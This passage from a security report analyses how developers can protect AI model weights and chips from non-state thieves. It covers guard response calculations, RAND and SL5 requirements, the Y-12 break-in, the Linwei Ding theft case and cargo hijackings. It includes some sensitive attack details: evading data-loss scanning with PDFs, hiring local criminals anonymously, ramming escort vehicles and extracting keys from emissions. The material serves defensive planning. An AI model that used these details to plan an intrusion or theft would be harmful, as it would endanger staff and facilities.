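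Another weakness is that multiplying the chances assumes the sensors fail independently, when a power cut or a bored operator can defeat all of them together. EASI also covers only one route at a time, and intruders may choose a different one, such as the loading dock or the roof. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1* searches a site for the routes where intruders are least likely to be interrupted. *Adversary Path Analysis of a Physical Protection Design Using a Stochastic Approach* adds that EASI doesn't show how uncertain its answer is. The paper's software runs the calculation many times with varying inputs and can include an insider who helps the intruders. A developer without such software can at least repeat the calculation with pessimistic numbers.

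Guards who arrive in time may still lose, so Sandia National Laboratories' training course *Evaluating the Physical Protection System Design* (2007) treats the chance of neutralising the intruders as a separate measure. If guards interrupt 90 per cent of attempts and win 70 per cent of the confrontations, they stop 63 per cent of attempts. A lone guard evidently did little to improve the chance of winning at a Chicago data centre cited by RAND, where robbers overpowered the guard and took server equipment in the fourth break-in there in two years.

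### When a data thief has finished

Uranium thieves have to carry the material away, but people can steal model weights in several ways, each of which gives guards a different amount of time to respond. Copying a 2-terabyte file over a 10-gigabit connection takes 27 minutes, far longer than most doors would hold. Pulling out the drives is much quicker, although encrypted drives are useless without their keys. Planting a small device takes seconds, and the thieves have succeeded if they leave unnoticed. Guards who arrive after that, find nobody and reset the alarm have not stopped the theft.

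In *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners*, Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) recommends deterring, detecting and delaying forcible attacks, starting with a site that looks well defended from outside. Against covert attacks, it recommends barriers, access control and detection as close to the asset as possible. It notes that these measures also help against insiders. The interruption calculation fits forcible attacks well. For covert ones, a developer should ask how likely someone is to notice the visit at all, and what staff search afterwards.

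### What RAND asks of a site at SL2 and SL3

RAND's physical requirements at SL2 are modest. Guards protect the data centre, only authorised people may enter, and staff restrict and log visits. A developer that keeps its weights with a standard cloud provider automatically meets the guarding requirement. Its own offices need cameras, alarms and guards, which the landlord may supply. The developer must, however, own and manage the card readers on its secure areas.

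At SL3, every path from a public space to the machines must have at least two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints at all times. The developer or a high-end security company must run security, not the building's owner. Staff search the premises for intruders frequently, perhaps every hour, and testers regularly try to get in. These rules add to the monthly search for unauthorised devices.

The two doors matter most, because each can both detect intruders and delay them. But RAND doesn't specify how long a door should hold or how soon guards should arrive. The hypothetical site above has two locked doors and a fence, yet with guards 15 minutes away, the chance of interrupting the intruders is zero. A developer that wants SL3 to protect against a forcible attack has to set both times itself.

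Hourly searches would probably miss intruders who need 390 seconds after crossing the fence, because that is only about a ninth of the time between searches of any given spot. Searches work better against people who hide in the building until everyone else has left.

RAND's examples suggest that thieves get in by deception more often than by force. At the London offices of the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui, attackers posing as overnight cleaners installed devices that recorded keystrokes, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Two locked doors don't help if staff let an impostor through both. RAND reports that almost 12 per cent of more than 20,000 publicly disclosed American data breaches had some physical element, though it warns that the source may define "physical" differently. It also points out that organisers can limit their own risk by anonymously hiring local criminals to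 go in.

Doors, cameras and alarms usually depend on computers, which gives intruders another way to defeat them. RAND cites activists who gained access to live pictures and recordings from hundreds of thousands of cameras sold by Verkada. Burglars with the same access could look for blind spots or switch the cameras off. Sandia National Laboratories (2005) warned that analysts assessed physical and computer security separately and so missed attacks in which hackers disable a sensor before anyone approaches the fence. The computers that run locks and alarms therefore need as much protection as the servers behind the doors.

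### What the SL5 draft adds

Thiergart and colleagues base most of their draft's physical requirements for SL5 on US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They divide a site into Red Zones, where systems may have access to protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. All the weight enclaves are in Red Zones. The draft is designed to defend against the strongest states, so a developer worried about criminals and terrorists needs to pick out the parts that also help against those groups.

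| Addition | What it guards against | Value against non-state actors |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous walls, floor and ceiling, normally without windows | Entry above a false ceiling, under a raised floor or through a duct | High |
| Pairs of interlocking doors with sensors that notice a second person | Someone who follows an employee in or borrows a badge | High |
| Sensors on every entry point and motion detectors inside | Intruders who get past the doors or hide | High |
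| Guards who respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes | Intruders who need longer than that | High, if the barriers hold long enough |
| Hardened, alarmed conduits for cables that leave the zone | Tapping or tampering with cables | Moderate, since encryption already protects the data |
| Soundproofing | Eavesdropping through the walls | Low |
| Radio shielding, filtered power supplies and shielded racks | Reading secrets from signals that equipment gives off | Low, except in shared buildings |

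The interlocking doors are probably the best value in the table. Only one of the two opens at a time, so a person has to stand between them while the system checks who they are and whether they are alone. An impostor can't get in just by catching a closing door, and a guard can hold a suspect between the doors. These doors are available now and don't interfere with the servers.

The draft's response times depend on how staff store the secrets. Guards have 5 minutes to respond if the material is accessible outside a container, and 15 minutes if staff lock it in a government-approved container before they leave. The longer time is reasonable only because the container delays an intruder. A running server has the weights loaded and ready to use, so it is more like a document on a desk than one in a safe. On the invented site, guards have a 0.9 chance of interrupting the intruder if they respond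 in 5 minutes, and no chance if they take 15.

Shielding is the hardest purchase to justify for a developer concerned only about non-state actors. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals and disturbs its power supply, and a skilled attacker can sometimes use these effects to work out what it is processing. RAND says many people consider it infeasible to leak complete weights this way, because the signals carry so little data. But they can carry an encryption key. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with equipment that cost $3,000, which a criminal group could afford. The group would also need rare expertise, a place close to the developer's equipment, and a copy of the encrypted file.

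A developer that expects to need protection against state attackers later has a reason to decide early. Thiergart and colleagues chose requirements that take years to prepare, and warn that nobody can add them at short notice. For example, building a sealed, shielded room inside a working data centre would require moving the servers out first.

### Shared buildings

In a colocation building, an operator rents space, power and cooling to many customers, who install their own servers. Other tenants, the operator's technicians and repair contractors have good reasons to be inside, so the fence and outer door don't stop them.

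On the invented site, a dishonest tenant with a valid badge starts at the vault. The sensor there is excellent, but only 180 seconds of delay remain and the guards take 300 seconds to arrive, so they are always too late. The same building and guards stop 90 per cent of outsiders. Escorts and background checks reduce the number of dishonest people in the corridors, but they can't restore the delay that a tenant bypasses. The developer has to start its calculation of detection and delay at its own door, and put enough of both behind it.

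At SL3, RAND wants someone other than the building's owner to run the security, which is difficult for a tenant because, according to NPSA, the operator is responsible for the perimeter, site and building in most data centres. A tenant can comply by hiring guards for its own suite and treating the operator's fence as extra protection. SL3 also forbids sharing machines with other organisations, but RAND doesn't require a separate room until SL4, so a wire cage in a hall full of other companies' servers might qualify at SL3. A separate room with its own alarm is better even against ordinary criminals, because neighbours can't watch the staff at work, pass a tool through the mesh or lift a floor panel next to the cage. It also makes it harder for someone renting the space next door to pick up stray signals, which is the main way a non-state actor might try to collect them.

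NPSA lists other weak points that come with the building:

- Large ventilation and waste-water ducts may let a person in, so they need grilles. Insiders could use smaller ones to pass equipment out of a secure area without going through the checks, and a mesh prevents that.
- The covers over underground cable chambers need locks and sensors.
- In the meet-me room, where different companies' networks connect, data may pass without encryption. The tenant doesn't control this room, so it should encrypt everything before it leaves its own suite.
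- The building management system controls cooling and power. NPSA asks owners whether it connects to customers' networks and whether staff operate it from a secure area rather than the reception desk.

RAND describes how thieves stole customer data from the American retailer Target by first breaking into the systems of its heating and air-conditioning contractor, then using the contractor's access to Target's network. A data centre depends on cooling much more than a shop does, so its cooling contractors are likely to visit and connect more often.

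A developer that rents space has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. NPSA recommends that operators give customers security details at that stage, under a confidentiality agreement. The developer should ask how long guards have taken to reach its part of the building during past alarms, who else can open its doors, and which contractors come at night. An operator that won't answer, or gives only the number of cameras, hasn't provided what the developer needs for the calculation.

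### Gaps in the existing standards

Operators often answer questions about security by citing a certificate. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares the needs of a site that trains frontier models with widely used standards, including ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls. Its main finding is that none of these standards was designed for AI training, although many of their requirements remain useful there.

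Several of the gaps get worse once an intruder is inside the building. Most security products inspect traffic entering or leaving a network, but a training cluster also carries enormous amounts of traffic between its own chips, where there are no inspection points. Someone who connects a device inside the cluster may therefore escape monitoring that would catch an attacker coming from the internet. The management network gives access to many machines at once, so a compromise there can spread across the cluster. The standards also don't adequately cover checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training, even though each one is portable.

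The study identifies one specifically physical gap in data centre standards. Outside classified sites, they rarely call for protection against stray signals. That matters for defence against states. A bigger problem for defence against criminals is that neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor SOC 2 specifies how soon guards must reach an intruder, so a site could pass both audits with guards who always arrive too late.

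Servers could respond to an intruder faster than guards. When an alarm sounds at the inner door, the servers could erase the decryption keys from memory and shut down within seconds, before the intruder reaches the racks. But a false alarm would then stop a training run that uses thousands of expensive chips. The Foundation for American Innovation lists the cost of lost computing time among the factors that complicate decisions about containing an attack. A sensible compromise would be to automatically shut down only the machines in the affected room, and only when two different sensors detect an intruder.

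The study covers only model-training sites with one owner and one tenant, not shared buildings or sites that serve customers. It recommends that operators start from NIST's strictest general set of controls and write down where AI equipment needs something different. Thiergart and colleagues base their SL5 draft on the same NIST catalogue, which should make it easier for a developer to move from one to the other.

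### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012 and had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country. Early on 28 July that year, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the building that holds its highly enriched uranium. Oak Ridge Today, a local news outlet, reported that they allegedly spray-painted slogans on the building and splashed it with human blood. According to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article by the watchdog group POGO, they sang and chanted there until a single guard appeared 20 minutes later.

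The case shows that a site can have expensive sensors and still fail to respond to an intrusion. The US Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for the site, and its Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes failures at almost every step between the sensor and the guard. The activists never got inside, and they weren't trying to steal anything, so the case doesn't prove that thieves could have taken uranium.

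The sensors worked, at least in part, and guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off. But a fixed camera covering the place where the activists entered had been out of service for about six months. An officer inside the building checked the area with a movable camera, which the rules didn't allow for this purpose because an intruder can watch where it points. The camera showed the activists cutting a fence, but he missed them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking out of the window or gun port beside him. When the activists began hitting the wall with a hammer, officers assumed they were maintenance workers, who often turned up at night without warning.

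The response was no better. Nobody sent a guard promptly, and the one who eventually came stayed in his vehicle briefly to take a call from a supervisor. He told investigators he didn't notice the activists until they walked up and "surrendered". He then let them wander about and take things out of their backpacks, and he didn't draw his weapon or keep it out of their reach. A supervisor finally secured the scene.

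In the EASI calculation, these failures reduce the chance that an alarm leads to a response. If operators at the invented site with guards 300 seconds away ignore half of all alarms, independently at each sensor, the chance of interruption falls from 0.9 to 0.55, although every sensor works as before. The failures at Y-12 weren't independent. Both POGO and a senior official interviewed by the inspector general linked them to frequent false alarms, which lead operators to ignore all the sensors together.

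Money and management problems also weakened security. During the building's construction, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the DOE agency that oversees the site, had dropped plans for an additional barrier around it, which some officials attributed to the budget. The security contractor had ended nightly patrols of the interior and reduced roving patrols. One company ran the cameras and alarms while another employed the guards, so only the government was in charge of both. Maintenance staff had to install $85 million of security improvements on top of their normal repairs, and the backlog of broken equipment grew.

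Managers could have noticed most of this months earlier. They received a list of broken security equipment every day, but never worked out the combined effect of the faults on any one part of the site. A developer can do that by putting each day's faults into the interruption calculation. Managers who see how much a fault lowers the chance of interruption are unlikely to wait six months to repair it. On the invented site with guards 360 seconds away, a fault that reduces the chance of detection at the fence from 0.5 to 0.1 also reduces the chance of interruption to 0.1.

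Y-12 had classed its cameras as less than critical, so repairs could wait, whereas a similar site in Texas classed its own as critical. Staff tested only whether equipment sent a signal, so they missed a broken feature that would probably have detected the activists as soon as they entered the security zone. A useful test would have been to send someone to the fence at night and measure how long a guard took to see them.

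Temporary fixes also hid the problem. When a device failed, the site could send an officer to look instead, and federal officials believed they couldn't demand a repair while this substitute was in place. One official admitted that substitutes could become permanent. An expiry date on each one would have forced somebody to decide whether to repair the device or openly accept the risk. The number of substitutes in use, the age of the oldest pending repair and the rate of false alarms would each have been a warning before July.

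Before the 2012 break-in at Y-12, senior officials relied on favourable reports that came largely from the contractors' assessments of themselves. An independent review in May 2012 found a high probability of detecting intruders, but it covered only the alarm system. Even the tests of the guards weren't always reliable. In 2004 the DOE Office of Inspector General had found that guards at Y-12 saw computer simulations of test scenarios in advance. After the break-in, it reported that an inspector had found a copy of a test for the guards in a patrol vehicle the day before they were due to take it.

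## Controlling the people who are allowed in

An employee with a valid badge can walk from the street to the servers without setting off an alarm. Guards respond to alarms, so they have no chance of interrupting that person, however thick the walls are. The same applies to cleaners, contractors and repair technicians, and to anyone who bribes or threatens one of them. Chip thieves may similarly use a complicit lorry driver.

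The experts who advised RAND in 2024 gave very different estimates of how feasible bribery, extortion and similar attacks were, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and that developers should work hard to reduce it. RAND's list of attacks also includes getting the attackers' own person hired.

RAND adds that controls on insiders also protect against outsiders who take over an employee's account or laptop. Such an intruder starts with the employee's access, so even a developer that trusts all its staff has reason to limit what each of them can do.

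### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 to work on its supercomputing data centres, and gave him access to confidential information about them. The indictment, summarised in the US Department of Justice's March 2024 press release *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, alleges that Ding uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. To avoid the software that scans for confidential data leaving Google's network, he allegedly copied the contents of files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those.

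About three weeks after the first upload, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as its chief technology officer. He spent five months in China from October 2022 and met investors there. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. That December, according to the indictment, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as though he was at work while he was in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* describes the employee as an intern.

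Google noticed none of this until late December 2023, when it heard that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Security staff then found camera footage of someone else scanning Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, according to the indictment quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. By then, 19 months had passed since the first upload and almost eight since the last.

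According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, evidence at Ding's trial in January 2026 showed that he had taken more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. He had told potential investors that he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's technology. His lawyers argued that the documents weren't trade secrets. They also argued that prosecutors were turning Google's rules for employees into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

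The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because he saw no sign that Ding had meant to give the secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). In an earlier order he had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding wanted to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On those findings, Ding was a non-state insider acting for personal gain.

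In September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

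### Fewer people with access

The first control is to let fewer people in. Suppose each person with access to the weights has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to steal them in any year. The chance of at least one attempt is then 39 per cent with 500 such people and 5 per cent with 50. Nobody knows the true figure per person, but as long as it is small, the chance of an attempt falls roughly in proportion to the number of people.

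Restricting access causes delays, because researchers have to wait for a colleague who has it. There is also a lower limit on how many people need access. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five employees once leave and sickness are included, so keeping a pair on duty takes about ten. RAND's SL3 limit of 20 people who can copy the weights leaves some room for that.

The number of people with access tends to rise again over time. Managers grant access for an urgent job and forget to remove it, and engineers who change teams keep their old permissions. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues assign a sensitivity level to each position rather than to the person who holds it, and they want the developer to review every position at least once a year. An expiry date on each permission, like the one for each copy of the weights, would end most forgotten access sooner.

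### Vetting and the five sensitivity levels

The draft has five levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Each level adds to the obligations of the one below. By comparison, the US government sorts its national security positions into three levels, according to *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

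| Level | Checks and monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Background form, repeat screening every 18 months, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Much the same, with more frequent screening | The same |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees | Giving notice of travel, working under dual authorisation |
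| SenL-5 | Interviews, intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems, repeat screening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

Everyone fills in a form that the draft calls a "Private SF-86", after the long questionnaire for American security clearance applicants. The employer then checks the answers against sources a private company may lawfully use. Interviews and investigators make vetting expensive, and a new employee may wait a long time for access. The draft allows provisional access in the meantime if the developer adds other safeguards.

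Ding's case suggests both the value and the limits of vetting. There would have been little to find when Google hired him, because he began copying files about three years later and received the job offer from China after his first upload. Screening every 13 months would probably have taken place at least once during his 11 months of copying. But he hid his Chinese companies from Google, so he would presumably have left them off a screening form too, and investigators would have needed to find them independently.

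Vetting can also become mere paperwork. The UK government's *IPSA Accreditation Guide* (2021), which covers companies whose staff hold British security vetting, calls for "aftercare" that goes well beyond annual forms and includes monitoring, disciplinary procedures and support for staff in difficulty. NIST's guidance, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, cites compelling evidence that disgruntlement and conflict with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime. A manager is more likely to notice these signs than an investigator who visits once a year. The draft therefore has security, legal and human resources staff share what they know and suspend someone's access when the warning signs build up.

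Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5. A developer can't get government clearances for its staff on its own because, as RAND explains in its work on federal vetting, an applicant needs a government agency as sponsor and a job that requires access to classified information. The Thiergart draft suggests getting around this through classified contracts, arrangements for the government to share information, and new legislation.

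Government vetting matters less to a developer that worries mainly about criminals and idealists. Government investigators know far more than a company about foreign intelligence services, but employers can often find criminal convictions, false qualifications and undisclosed businesses themselves. Neither governments nor employers are good at spotting someone with a clean record and strong convictions. Edward Snowden, for example, held a government clearance when he copied American intelligence files in 2013.

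### Escorts

Most repair technicians, electricians and cleaners need to enter a server room at some point, but they can be escorted. The SL5 draft allows only SenL-5 staff to enter a Red Zone without an escort. A SenL-5 employee must accompany everyone else continuously, including suppliers and SenL-4 staff, and the developer logs everything the escorted person does. The draft also requires two authorised people to be present at all times, so a four-hour repair appears to use eight hours of the most carefully vetted employees' time, and ten such repairs a week would occupy two of these employees full time.

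Escorts will be tempted to cut corners. Someone who spends every Tuesday watching a technician replace drives is likely to start answering messages or escorting three technicians at once. Even an attentive escort can't tell a repair from tampering without understanding the work. Officers at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant made a similar mistake when they took the hammering of activists who had broken in for maintenance.

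A developer can make an escort's job easier by providing a work order that names the machine, the parts and the expected time. The escort counts parts in and out and stops anything that isn't on the order. The developer can occasionally test whether the escort objects when a technician, on the developer's instructions, opens the wrong cabinet.

### The two-person rule

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone in a sensitive area. The digital version, dual authorisation, blocks sensitive commands until two people approve them. The SL5 draft uses both, and requires at least one SenL-5 custodian to approve any operation on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues consider the rule particularly important because private vetting is limited.

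If one custodian in 100 is dishonest and custodians can act alone, that one person is enough for a theft. If two must act together and are chosen at random, the chance that both are dishonest is about 1 in 10,000. The chance is higher if dishonest people seek each other out, as friends with the same political convictions might well do.

NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. If two of 20 custodians are conspiring and can choose their own shifts, they can work together tomorrow. If a computer instead picks one pair at random each day, it has a 1 in 190 chance of picking those two on any given day. Over 250 working days, though, they have a 73 per cent chance of sharing at least one shift. Random pairing therefore works best when the developer announces each pair at the last minute and outbound limits make one shift too short to remove the weights.

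The weak point of two-person approval is the second person's attention. If 99 requests in 100 are routine, an approver soon stops reading them, and the developer pays a second person without getting their judgement. The developer can reduce this problem by requiring a second approval only for a few actions, such as copying the weights, releasing a key or raising an outbound limit. It can also insert occasional false requests that the approver should refuse, and count how many are approved.

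Someone can help a thief without sharing the thief's aims. The employee who scanned Ding's badge told Google that Ding had asked them to, and an intern may find it hard to refuse a senior engineer. Staff need a way to report such requests without publicly accusing a colleague.

NIST also advises organisations to consider emergencies in which waiting for a second person could endanger people. A person acting alone should always be able to cut the power or leave the room, but not to unlock the weights.

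### Logs, badges and leavers

At SL3, RAND recommends that staff continuously review sensitive uses of the weights, that software flag unusual ones, and that employees know about this monitoring. Door records need similar review. Google had footage of the false badge scans but apparently had no reason to check it until it heard about Ding's company.

If guards had compared the camera picture with the badge photograph for one entry in five, they would have had a 49 per cent chance of catching at least one of the three scans. Software could compare every entry, or flag a badge used in California while its owner logs in from another country. Someone has to investigate each flag, and frequent false alarms would do the same harm here as at Y-12. Preventing false scans may take less work than detecting them. The SL5 draft requires interlocking doors that check more than one proof of identity, and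 a fingerprint is harder to lend than a badge.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Comprehensive Security Briefing* tells employees to renew their badges when their clearance changes and return them when they no longer need access to the site. Administering this costs little, but the usual problem is that nobody tells the security office about the change, especially when an employee moves to another team and still comes to the same building every day. Contractors are harder to track, because their employer may know who has left long before the developer does. Their computer accounts need the same attention as their badges, since outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor in April 2026.

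Removing an employee's access on their last day stops them from returning, but it can't recover anything they have already taken. Ding downloaded Google's documents to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. Cancelling his badge and passwords the day before he resigned would not have recovered the copies already in his personal account.

### Privacy, employment law and nationality

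These controls intrude on people's lives, and most of the people they affect will never steal anything. If 2 of 1,000 employees are dishonest, and a monitoring system flags 90 per cent of dishonest employees and 5 per cent of honest ones, it will flag about two dishonest employees and 50 honest ones. A developer that dismissed everyone it flagged would be wrong about 96 per cent of them.

The best response to a flag is to ask questions or suspend the person's access for a few days, while keeping their job and pay unchanged. The sensitivity levels also help, since only a small group needs interviews and intensive monitoring. NIST warns that using personnel records this way could raise significant privacy concerns, and it wants lawyers involved. A developer can go further by keeping background files from the employee's managers and deleting them after a fixed time.

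Some of the draft's obligations may also conflict with employment law. California, where several leading developers are headquartered, voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so restrictions on former custodians may be hard to enforce there. Confidentiality agreements are easier to enforce. The draft leaves differences between countries to a separate document on the levels.

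American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. This matters here because Ding is a Chinese national and a permanent resident of the United States, and some companies may conclude from his case that they should keep Chinese staff away from sensitive work. *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), issued by the ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies, forbids unlawful discrimination even in government vetting and requires investigators to treat people fairly. NIST's guidance on outside suppliers does list citizenship and nationality among possible screening criteria, so a developer that adopts it needs legal advice about when those two criteria apply.

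Nationality is also a poor way to identify the insiders who matter here. Ding wanted to make money from his own company, a motive that people of any nationality can have. His secret executive job, months of undisclosed fundraising and false attendance record were much better reasons to investigate him than his nationality.

A foreign government or a gang can threaten an employee's relatives abroad, but someone with debts or an affair to hide can also face extortion. A developer can ask everyone with access to report threats and promise that reporting one won't end their career, because an employee who expects to lose the job for being vulnerable has a reason to keep quiet.

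### Know-how is harder to contain

Ding took documents about how to build and run a supercomputer. A limit on outbound data that would delay the theft of model weights for months would do almost nothing to stop the theft of such documents. As plain text, 2,000 pages come to about 6 megabytes, which would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in under a minute. PDFs with diagrams would be larger, but still tiny compared with a model.

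Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. These exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, so a developer can't gather them in one guarded place. An engineer can reveal one in a conversation, a conference talk or a job interview without copying a file. The experts they consulted rated these human routes as highly feasible for attackers at all five levels, from amateurs to the strongest states.

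Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, someone who steals two years of algorithmic insights can get the same result with an eighth of the computing power.

Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge their work requires. Someone who tunes the network cables doesn't need to know the training method, and few people need to know how everything fits together. Their third security level, designed to protect against criminals and insiders, adds formal classification of information, an insider-threat programme and separate network segments. They think developers can probably start implementing it now without drastically changing their organisations.

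The two highest levels would change daily life much more. They include isolated offices, vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to hurt productivity more than equivalent protection for weights, because the restrictions have to cover people and conversations. Researchers who can't discuss their work will also miss each other's mistakes, and some may leave for a competitor with looser rules, taking what they know with them.

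A developer doesn't have to protect its weights and its insights equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that aims for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights. Protecting the weights more makes sense for defence against non-state actors. Even with Google's documents, Ding needed investors, engineers and thousands of chips to build his supercomputer.

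## Protecting chips from the factory to the rack

AI chips are outside guarded data centres for a good part of their lifespan. On the way from the factory, several companies handle them and they travel on ordinary roads. A few years later, their first owner sells or scraps them. Stolen chips contain no model weights, but someone who already has a model can run it on them without any cloud company seeing what they do with it.

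### Who holds a chip, and what they write down

Most advanced AI chips begin on silicon wafers in Taiwan. Packaging firms join the finished chips to fast memory, and server makers then mount them on boards, usually eight to a server. Nvidia's largest systems put 72 chips in one rack.

| Stage | Who holds the chip | What record exists | How it can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A contract chipmaker, usually TSMC | Wafer counts and test results | Staff record a working chip as scrap |
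| Packaging and testing | A packaging firm | Batch records and each chip's electronic identity | Staff keep rejects or spares |
| Server assembly | A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro | Serial numbers linking chips, boards and servers | Burglars or employees take parts |
| Distribution | A distributor, sometimes several in a row | Invoices and the customer's stated address | A front company buys the servers |
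| Transport | A trucking firm, often a subcontractor | Delivery papers, driver's details, tracking data | An impostor or a dishonest driver takes the load |
| Delivery and storage | Data centre staff | Receipts and a stock list | Nobody counts a delivery, or staff take spares |
| Use | The operator | Network inventory and repair log | A technician reports a working part as broken |
| Resale or disposal | A broker or recycler | Sale contract or destruction certificate | The recycler sells what it promised to destroy |

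Chips stolen early in the supply chain are the least useful to someone who wants to run a model, because a bare chip needs memory and a board designed for it, which few companies can make. A finished server needs only electricity, cooling and a network cable, so protection against misuse matters most from server assembly onwards.

Each company that handles a shipment keeps its own records, and usually nobody sees all of them. Delivery papers may show that a driver signed for six pallets, but not that every server on the invoice was in the boxes. It would be better if both sides checked serial numbers at each handover, signed for them and sent the owner a copy of the signed list the same day. If a server then disappeared, the owner would at least know which company had it last.

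Old chips need the same care. Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* reports that even five-year-old servers with Nvidia's A100 chips have tripled in price amid a black market in China. An operator that pays a recycler to destroy such servers should witness the destruction, because the recycler could make far more by selling them.

### The freight thefts of 2025 and 2026

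Cargo thieves now steal less often but take more valuable loads. CargoNet, a theft-tracking service owned by the data company Verisk, counted 3,594 thefts in 2025, down from 3,854 the year before. *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the average haul rose that year from about $200,000 to nearly $275,000, and that losses reached $725 million. In the second quarter of 2026, CargoNet recorded 677 thefts in the United States and Canada, 26 per cent fewer than a year earlier, but losses rose from $135.7 million to $304.6 million. Reporting is voluntary, so the true totals are higher.

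In December 2024, thieves took more than $7 million in Nvidia chips from a warehouse in Burlingame, California, the day before the chips were due at a Supermicro site in San Jose. Federal prosecutors later charged six men over that theft and others worth as much as $22 million in all, according to SFist's *Alleged SoCal Tech Burglar Crew Charged With Stealing $22 Million* (2025). The crew allegedly broke into warehouses and emptied trailers while drivers waited at red lights. An earlier raid on the two alleged ringleaders' home had turned up radio jammers and walkie-talkies.

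In July 2025, a truckload of semiconductors and Apple products worth about $15 million disappeared in Reno, Nevada. Police found the empty trailer two weeks later in California, about 280 miles away. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* reports that another loss in Reno, in 2026, totaled $38 million.

Two thefts in 2026 were more violent. NBC News reported both in an investigation that put thefts of data centre equipment since June above $100 million. In one, a car hit the vehicle escorting a trailer with $13 million of server equipment to Fayetteville, Georgia. The escorts, who included off-duty police officers, had to stop, and the trailer drove on and vanished. In the other, a car hit the escort of a $10 million load of server rack parts bound from California to Texas. A tracking application was following that load, but IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal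 Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* says investigators found that someone had apparently faked its coordinates.

WIRED described two very similar attacks in August. In one, a driver rear-ended the escort car and fled. In the other, a car nudged the escort into a spin, a technique police use to end chases, as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Organized Thieves Are Targeting AI Server Chips With Violent Highway Hijackings* (2026). These may be the same two thefts, because both news organisations used Gerardo Pachuca, a former Los Angeles sheriff's detective who investigates cargo theft, as a source. But the destinations differ, as the loads WIRED described were going to Southern California.

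The evidence for these attacks is good but incomplete. According to TechSpot, Pachuca gave too few details for WIRED to verify the attacks, and five police agencies couldn't confirm them either. But two other people in freight security had heard of such attacks, and Overhaul, a shipment-monitoring company, had already issued an alert about a suspected one in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Truck News' *Security firm warns of new tactic targeting escort-protected shipments*, Overhaul believed the crash might have been deliberate but said investigators had not confirmed any connection with the theft.

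All three freight specialists who spoke to WIRED suspected the truck drivers of taking part. Both of Pachuca's cases also involved recently sold motor carrier numbers, the federal registrations that identify American trucking firms. A gang with such a number can book a load in the name of a company that has done honest business for years.

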